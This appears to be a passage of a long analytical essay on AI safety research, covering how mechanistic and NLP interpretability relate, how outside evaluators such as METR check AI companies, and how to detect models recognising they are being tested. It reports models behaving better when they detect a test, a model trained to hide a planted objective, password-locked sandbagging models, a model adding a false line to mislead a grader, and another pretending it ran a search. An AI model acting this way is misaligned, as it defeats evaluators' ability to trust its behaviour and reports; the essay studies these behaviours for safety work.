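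But separate forums and vocabulary explain the missing citations better than a difference in aims does, since a researcher who uses an old method for a new purpose can still cite it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, found that searching for "mechanistic interpretability" misses relevant papers whose authors may not know the term. Such a search will return mostly one community's work, and a newcomer who relies on it may reasonably conclude that the other doesn't exist. Estimates of interpretability's growth based on keyword counts have the same weakness.

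### An inheritance from neuroscience?

Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the mechanistic community took nearly all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the tradition that models the mind as a network of simple units. He is responding to people who often call the field pre-paradigmatic, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a science whose members don't yet share concepts, methods and standards. His account also challenges the assumption behind the argument over credit, that NLP is the community's closest relative.

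He gives many parallels between neuroscience and interpretability. Neuroscientists already thought that a brain could spread one representation over many neurons. They burned or cooled parts of brains to see what stopped working, much as interpretability researchers disable parts of a network. They also celebrated the discovery of a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported one that responded to Donald Trump.

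Sharkey's history of the field's first crisis is more persuasive than these parallels. In the late 2010s, interpretability researchers struggled with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists may have noticed the same phenomenon by 1998. From 2022, interpretability researchers adopted sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, as the solution. Neuroscientists had used it since the 1990s. On this account, the mechanistic community overlooked the neuroscience literature as well as the NLP literature.

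In the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a reader with a background in neuroscience pointed out that many of the borrowed ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were less separate, so it is a stretch to credit them to neuroscience. They also noted that almost every experimental science disables things to see what changes. This is a strong objection to the parallel with brain lesions but a weak one to the parallel with sparse dictionary learning, a much more specific technique. Another commenter asked why the account left out other research on explaining AI systems.

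An inherited method may also be poor. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes a thought experiment about applying neuroscientists' methods to a microprocessor, a device that engineers understand completely. Disabling its parts one by one would not reveal how it is organised. Sharkey agrees that nobody has to be happy with the paradigm he describes. He concedes that his view is subjective, and that someone who sees the field as part of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

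If researchers can choose which earlier work counts as the field's origin to suit their own training, the field's history cannot establish a boundary between mechanistic and NLP interpretability. The two communities' histories even share a starting point. Sharkey et al. and Mueller et al. both suggest that mechanistic interpretability arguably began in 1986, when researchers working on backpropagation examined the weights of a small network to see what it had learned.

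### Are the communities merging?

Joint publications suggest that the two communities are converging. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AI safety organisations and universities. They include Nanda and Atticus Geiger, who led the other group that used patching in 2020.

The other main example is a survey that Mueller and colleagues first released in 2024 as a history of "causal interpretability". The final version, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, with a new subtitle that mentions mechanistic interpretability, NLP and causal mediation analysis. Belinkov and Samuel Marks of Anthropic are co-authors. The survey sorts methods by the part of the model they treat as the cause, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the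 activations, so a paper's place in it doesn't depend on who wrote it. David Bau and Eric Todd of Northeastern University helped write both papers.

Teaching materials also use the shared vocabulary. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, introduces activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis.

Sharing a name is weaker evidence that the two communities have merged than sharing work would be. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers adopting the word "mechanistic" partly because it attracts students, funders and growing workshops. In 2024, they found that mechanistic researchers still preferred machine learning conferences and new workshops to BlackboxNLP. The 2026 survey also reports little unity, since most studies still use their own evaluation methods.

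The two communities also still differ in their aims. In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for that meeting, advised the field to diversify away from AI safety, partly because Potts saw no clear case in which interpretability had yet made models safer. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, also values what the research could offer linguistics and cognitive science. Someone who joined the field to prevent a catastrophe might find his advice hard to accept, even if they use the same tools.

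### The clearest accident so far

The boundary between the two communities is weak when judged by method. Researchers in both publish correlational work as well as experiments in which they replace a model's internal values and measure the result.

The best argument for a real difference is that safety may require a higher standard of proof. An average effect could be enough to show where a model stores gender, but it is not enough to find a pathway that makes a model deceive one user in ten thousand. Existing circuits don't meet that standard either. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts the researchers tested. NLP researchers also care about rare failures. Mueller and colleagues begin by asking whether a model refuses a request because it detects toxicity or merely because the request mentions a demographic group. A model that relies on the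 mention of a group will fail on new cases.

The boundary between the two communities does no better on the transfer test. Patching works the same way in both communities, and the criticisms of probes apply in both. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) used causal mediation analysis and automated circuit discovery on the same 144 attention heads to answer the same question. None of the complaints about reinvention involves a method that failed because it came from the other community.

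The history test also suggests that the division is an accident. It reflects the Circuits group's move from images to language, the forums its followers used and the programmes that recruited them. If the group had started with language models, its members would probably have met the NLP researchers sooner. Recruits from the alignment world might still have formed their own community, but nothing about neural networks would have required it.

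The two groups had little contact but arrived at similar methods, which also suggests that they share a real problem. People who start from grammar, image classifiers or fear of AI all end up examining the model's internals and changing its parts. The groups were only partly independent, because they drew on the same earlier research on neural networks. Still, the similarity supports the view that interpretability as a whole is a distinct area of research, and it makes the division within it look more arbitrary.

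This division is the clearest historical accident of those examined so far. The mathematics of agent foundations can at least be separated from experiments on models, and safety and ethics researchers study some different subjects. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite their own earlier papers as part of the NLP tradition, so they are not neutral, but the match between patching and mediation analysis doesn't depend on their account.

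The line is not a very useful convention either. They credit the mechanistic community with much of interpretability's new popularity, and a separate identity probably helped it recruit. But a useful division of labour would give the two communities different work, and they were often doing the same work.

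## Evaluations as a research problem and as an outside check on companies

Mechanistic and NLP researchers did much the same work under two names, whereas "evaluations" is one name for two kinds of work. The first is the research problem of how to measure what a model can do or tends to do, which a company can work on by testing its own models. The second is independently checking what a company tells the public about its models, which only people outside the company can do.

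### How "evals" became a field

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's theory group, set up a team called ARC Evals. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC Evals became an independent non-profit in December 2023 and renamed itself METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Apollo Research, which focuses on models that deceive people, also started in 2023. That November the British government opened an AI Safety Institute and the US government announced one.

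Companies were creating demand for tests at the same time. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar framework in December. In such a policy, a company promises stronger protections once a model reaches some level of capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Someone has to decide which test result means that a model has reached that level, and the company's release dates may depend on the decision.

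So the field formed largely around a role that governments and companies wanted filled. METR still describes its mission as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, which is a service more than a scientific question. The national institutes have adopted more scientific language. Their network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The new name may partly reflect politics, since the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names in 2025.

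### Does the test measure the right thing?

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Merged code is easy to count, but most readers want to know how much more research the company gets done.

In July, METR (2026) used standard economic models to estimate this. One of them, the Cobb–Douglas model, can be written as

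output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of a researcher's time that went on coding before AI. If β is a half and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. If β is a third, the answer is 2. METR found that every model it tried put the gain from coding agents above 2, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of the new lines were padding, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and with β at a half the gain would fall from 2.8 to 2.

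Asking researchers directly doesn't settle the matter either. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value. Someone who uses AI to draw ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster, but may have needed only one chart.

### The most a model can do

A test score gives a lower limit on what a model can do, but safety decisions usually need an upper limit. Finding that upper limit is called elicitation. Suppose a model breaks into a test computer on 20 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, and one success is enough for an attacker. Better tools or more time to reason would raise that chance further.

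Evaluators often lack the resources to look that hard. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, held a workshop in July 2026 for nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety organisations. Its account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), mentions evaluations that use only a fraction of the computing power that models get in deployment.

Researchers can at least test their elicitation methods on models whose abilities they already know. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough, but further training without them was less reliable. This is a problem when testing whether a model can do something that no human expert can demonstrate.

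### From the test to ordinary use

If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test conversations, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. For a product that handles a million conversations a day, that allows up to about 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which may not be true, especially if the model detects that it is being tested.

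People can make a sample unrepresentative too. In METR's experiments, software developers supplied tasks and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. By February 2026, the sample lacked many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of AI's benefit was probably a lower bound. The newer study also paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150, which may explain some of the change.

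One remedy is to monitor models in use as well as test them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests alongside monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits by people trying to make the model misbehave.

### Why older fields had not solved this

Machine learning researchers have used benchmarks for decades, mostly to rank systems. An error that affects every system equally does not change a ranking, even if better tools would add 15 points to every model's score. But if a company has promised extra protections for models that score 50 or more, a test without those tools would wrongly clear a model that scores 40, since it would score 55 with them.

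The incentives also differ. A researcher who wants to top a leaderboard will work hard to get the best performance out of a model, so weak elicitation is rarely a concern. A company that must delay a release if the score is high has a reason to try less hard.

Benchmark researchers paid too little attention to validity. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025 and found that only about 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests to compare models.

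Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, had much of what was missing. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955 how to check whether a test measures an abstract trait such as anxiety. Psychometricians also developed item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. In a common form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

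where C is ability, D is difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. Evaluators now use this formula on models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, treats each benchmark as a question and each model as a candidate.

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks stop being useful. When α is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73 per cent. If the model is five units above the difficulty, another unit raises its score only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent, a change that a few badly written questions could hide.

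Some parts of psychometrics apply less well to AI models. A medical exam needn't test whether a doctor notices when a patient looks ill, because doctors who pass have usually learned that too, but a model with the same score may lack the skill. Psychometricians typically have thousands of test-takers, while evaluators have a few dozen models, many of them closely related. Human examiners also rarely mark candidates who know more than they do, but participants at the Seoul workshop heard about benchmarks on which models had already surpassed the expert graders.

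These differences might have justified a new branch of psychometrics, but they hardly explain why the founders of evaluation groups came mostly from AI safety. Schools, armies and employers had paid for psychological testing, but AI developers had little use for it until their models became capable enough to worry governments. By then, people from AI safety were already evaluating models.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

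Outside evaluators need access to a company and independence from it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds expertise as a third requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders would see the evidence and report their conclusions.

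The main result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI doing the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews.

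Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, measures of training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model, as METR's list shows in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. One of the best-known evaluation groups therefore based perhaps its most important findings of the year on records and interviews, without testing a model.

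METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and compared growth since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

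METR says the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If the rate has doubled and the causes' effects simply add together, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite its limits, including that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

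Access to recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it hard to argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could make that argument.

But readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that might speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

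Some outside evaluations involve less secrecy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies held back nothing important to the conclusions except what METR noted in the text. Evidence about the speed of AI research is probably more useful to a competitor than evidence about whether agents might escape control.

A disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report shows what an outsider can add. In the public version, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both sides had the same numbers and disagreed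 about how to describe them, so better statistics would not have resolved the dispute.

The wording mattered because crossing a threshold for accelerated progress has consequences under Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed.

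### Are evaluators like auditors?

Financial auditing is also a role, and it requires expertise. Auditors know how to sample transactions, how large an error has to be before it matters, and what to do when a client may be hiding something. The comparison suggests that evaluation can be both a science and a service.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report was similar work. Anthropic had cited a staff survey to argue that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Someone without training in measurement could have caught the miscount, but probably not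 the survey's other problems.

However, the comparison with auditing also separates the role of outside checker from the research problem. A company's accountants measure its profit and auditors check their figures, both using the same accounting standards. For evaluators, the counterpart to accounting is the science of measuring models, which company staff and academics can advance as well as METR can. The skill specific to outsiders is judging evidence that an interested party has selected.

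Evaluators are also much weaker than auditors. The law gives auditors a right to see a company's records, while Anthropic could turn down METR's requests. Auditors also have to allow for fraud. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR said its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. This arrangement is closer to peer review than to an audit, though laws that require audits of AI developers may change this.

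METR is more independent than an auditor in one respect, because it takes no fee from the companies it examines. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. But METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, and an evaluator without access can do little that an academic couldn't.

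Acting as an outside check also creates research problems that a company testing its own model would not have. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May, organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, on how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model. The proposed tools include zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

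### One label for two things

Research on evaluations can be done separately from outside checks on companies. A university group could solve elicitation on openly available models without entering a company. Outside checks depend only partly on that research. METR could have checked how Anthropic divides its computing power without a theory of what makes an evaluation valid, but it would have needed one to judge whether a model was dangerous. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) criticises oversight built on benchmarks, because models "perform for the test", and proposes governing through inquiry instead. If that worked, outside evaluators would depend less on tests. METR's use of interviews and internal records is a step in that direction.

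The methods differ as well. People who study measurement run experiments and fit statistical models. Outside evaluators also need rules about secrecy and conflicts of interest. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models only by codename.

By contrast, the method test shows only a weak boundary between evaluations and psychometrics, since item response theory works on models with modest changes. The history test supports the same conclusion. José Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) proposed a common way of measuring humans, animals and machines five years before ARC Evals existed. People with no connection to the safety institutes had already recognised the problem, and somebody would almost certainly have worked on it without those institutes.

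Complaints about measurement are weaker evidence that evaluations are a distinct field. FAR.AI's account of the Seoul workshop calls for reliable measurements and enforceable standards, and Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, describe an urgent need for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. Both may well be right, but a problem can be urgent and unsolved without belonging to a separate subfield. FAR.AI's list of faulty measurement tools also includes interpretability probes that models learn to evade, so measurement is a problem for researchers in both interpretability and evaluations.

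People with another history would have been less likely to put measurement research and outside checks under one label. In 2023 the same few groups did both, because hardly anyone else had the skills and the companies' permission. METR still does both. One of its aims, according to its November 2025 progress report, is to understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities. Its June 2026 progress report lists a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, research on how modelling assumptions affect METR's own results, and evaluation software that at least one government unit uses.

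It makes practical sense to keep the two together, because outside evaluators need to understand how tests fail, and internal data can improve research on measurement. But the same skills make evaluators attractive hires for the companies they examine. During the Anthropic assessment, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. American law makes some senior auditors wait a year before they take certain jobs with a client. A similar rule would help keep evaluators independent, but it might also make them harder to recruit, since few people can evaluate advanced models.

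## Where interpretability and evaluations need each other

Company staff and outside evaluators both have to assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it will with real users. The assumption can fail because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If evaluators can deal with this by studying behaviour alone, they can do their job without interpretability. The argument that they can't goes like this:

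1. A test supports a prediction about ordinary use only if the model behaves alike in both.
2. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.
3. The model's behaviour may not reveal whether it recognised the test.
4. So some of the evidence must come from inside the model.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Evaluators don't need a model to behave identically in tests and in use. If they knew that it misbehaved half as often in tests, they could double the test figure. Some tests don't require even a stable ratio, because a success proves the ability whether or not the model suspected it was being tested. Similar behaviour matters most when evaluators measure what a model tends to do, or when they take a low score as a sign that it lacks an ability.

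The best-known case of a model's awareness of being tested changing a result is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell unexpectedly to 0 per cent. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. An interpretability team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts to find a steering vector, a direction in the activations that represented being in a test. When the team subtracted this vector, misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

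Subtracting a vector can also disturb a model in other ways, and the DeepMind researchers say a core difficulty is showing that a change in behaviour isn't just a side effect. Results also vary between experiments. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering a much smaller model shifted the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random vectors had no effect. But this model became safer when steered towards "deployment" and riskier when steered towards "evaluation", the reverse of what happened with Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

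Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave together reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. So the second premise holds, but an evaluator who knows only that a model recognised a test can't tell whether to correct the result up or down.

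### What models say about being tested

Companies usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search a model's reasoning for statements such as "this may be a test", and they publish the rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Claude Opus 4.6 card of how misleading these rates can be. Britain's AI Security Institute found that spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0 per cent in the previous model, Opus 4.5, to 2.3 per cent in Opus 4.6. But when the institute asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test, correct detection rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent.

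However, asking a model afterwards is a behavioural method, and in this case it was enough to raise concern. But the question may prompt the model to notice clues it missed while working, and a deceptive model could lie. Evaluators can also change one clue at a time and see whether the model acts differently, without determining what it believed, though this works only for clues they have thought of.

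*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the statements of six open models with their activations. A probe could tell test questions from real users' messages fairly well in every model, but at least 93.9 per cent of the models' outputs showed no awareness of being tested. The correlation between the probe's score and the models' statements never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe.

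This is weaker evidence of hidden awareness than it appears. Test questions and real messages differ in style and subject, so the probe may have detected only the format of test questions. The models also rarely mentioned tests, which left little for any probe's results to correlate with. Still, the third premise is only that behaviour may fail to reveal awareness, and the figures for Opus 4.6 show that the usual way of checking for awareness does fail.

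### Would more realistic tests be enough?

If a model can't tell a test from ordinary use, nobody has to look inside it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this solution in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI, so they could take real conversations between users and an older model, remove the last reply, and have a new model write one instead. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

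When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures of awareness. When a type of misbehaviour changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

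The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They blame the error on differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

Rare failures are harder to detect. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a case. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with abilities or tools its predecessor lacked. The graders who look for deception rely on the model's written reasoning to judge its intent, so this method would also be less reliable if models learned to hide their reasons.

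Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, help to show that a realistic environment cannot always hide a test from a model. They separate cases where a model recognises a test by its artificial environment, such as a tool that gives fake-looking results, from cases where it recognises the test by the task itself. They built a close imitation of Anthropic's coding assistant and gave it tasks drawn from real use at their institute. The best of the models they tested could pick out the imitation only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research at an AI company, the models could still tell that it was a test.

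Souly and colleagues think that awareness of this second kind may be unavoidable, because models probably aren't yet used in many of the situations that worry evaluators most. They also point out that it may not matter, because if the same tasks occur in real use, the model will be just as suspicious there and the test will still be representative. This is a good reply for tasks that models already do, but it doesn't help with a situation that first arises after release, when the model may have good evidence that it isn't in a test. The argument for internal evidence is therefore strong for rare, high-stakes behaviour but weak for everyday failures.

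### Reading awareness from activations

Even where behaviour is not enough, looking inside will help only if the methods work. In May 2026 Anthropic published one whose results anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a model. The first receives one activation and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

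L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The natural language autoencoders in the paper remove 60 to 80 per cent of the error that someone would make by always guessing the average activation.

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers keep them readable by first training both copies on summaries of text. The descriptions still contain many invented details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and check those themes with other methods.

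To look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and described the activation at each one. They flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers.

| Source of transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
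| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Safety test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Real use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

The figures of 16 and 26 per cent come from two of the 16 evaluations, so they are not a range for benchmarks in general. The figure exceeded 5 per cent in ten of the 16, and in seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned a test.

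The percentages also depend on the choice of 50 tokens. If the descriptions were independent, signs of awareness in only 0.6 per cent of them would be enough to flag 26 per cent of transcripts. With ten tokens per transcript, the same rate would flag about 6 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise using the measure only for comparisons. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less awareness than the model openly stated.

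The results are fairly convincing as comparisons. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction. Making the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the method may hallucinate the thinking it is supposed to monitor. The comparisons only partly answer this objection, because they support the average but not any single description.

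### A test with a known answer

Nobody can check these methods against what Opus 4.6 believed. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model that marks its answers whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that do this by adding the symbol §. Further training removed nearly all talk of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol. When the prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol almost disappeared.

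They then used three methods to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version of each method had a median score of 0.66 for linear probes, 0.72 for a method that translates activations into likely words, and 0.63 for a model trained to answer questions about activations. These scores are inflated because each comes from the best of many versions.

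The experiment is a serious warning, but it has two limitations. It didn't include natural language autoencoders. The symbol also appeared mostly in answers to exam-style questions. It was in 99.7 per cent of answers to one general knowledge test but only 5.0 per cent of answers to a set of harmful requests, so predicting the symbol is not quite the same as detecting a model's suspicion that someone is testing its honesty.

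One of the directions that failed to predict the symbol could still control it. Its predictions were no better than guessing overall, but adding it to the activations raised the symbol's rate on the harmful requests from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and steering the other way cut the rate to 0.2 per cent. Heidari and colleagues similarly found that their probe barely predicted what models said about tests, but steering with it made the models say more about them.

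Evaluators may therefore be able to use a model's internals without understanding them well. They can run a test normally, run it again with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, and compare the behaviour, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker internal evidence than the argument seemed to require, and someone still has to rule out side effects of the suppression.

### The hidden-objective audit

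A model might conceal its objective as well as its awareness of being evaluated. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether investigators could discover an objective that researchers had planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The objective was to please reward models, the systems that score answers during training, even where those systems were biased. The model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

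Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective. Since this team lacked both the weights and the data, the contest doesn't show which of the two mattered.

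Later experiments with AI agents as investigators suggest that the data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them, so the tool may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents a natural language autoencoder that had never been trained on those documents. Without access to training data, these agents found the objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. This is good evidence that internal methods can reveal a motive directly, though the success rate is low. The autoencoder also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the documents'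 content. An auditor of a real model could also start with a copy of that model.

Reading the data was still easier when the right data were available. Agents that could search the early training text typically looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. If anything, the autoencoder distracted them. But a real model's motive may not come from any document that describes it so plainly.

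The autoencoder helped agents see what the model's odd habits had in common, but it didn't help them find many more of those habits. Agents could discover through ordinary conversation that the model puts chocolate in recipes, and evidence from inside the model helped explain why.

Anthropic has used the method in much the same way before releasing models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. In another case, reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers had told the model not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The descriptions suggested that the line was intended to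 mislead whoever graded the work. The model's visible reasoning never mentioned this intention.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team also used the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as its leading example when it announced in December 2025 that it was moving away from reverse-engineering whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues gave several reasons. Models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth investigating, such as evaluation awareness. Most existing interpretability methods struggled with long reasoning and agents that use tools. The team was also disappointed with its own progress, especially on sparse autoencoders, which it had worked on for much of 2024.

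The researchers had measured their work on sparse autoencoders by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce activations, but they couldn't tell from a smaller error what the tool was useful for. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected probes built from sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly didn't. They now recommend choosing a task that measures progress towards a safety goal, then trying the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down, they read its reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they clarified the prompt, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

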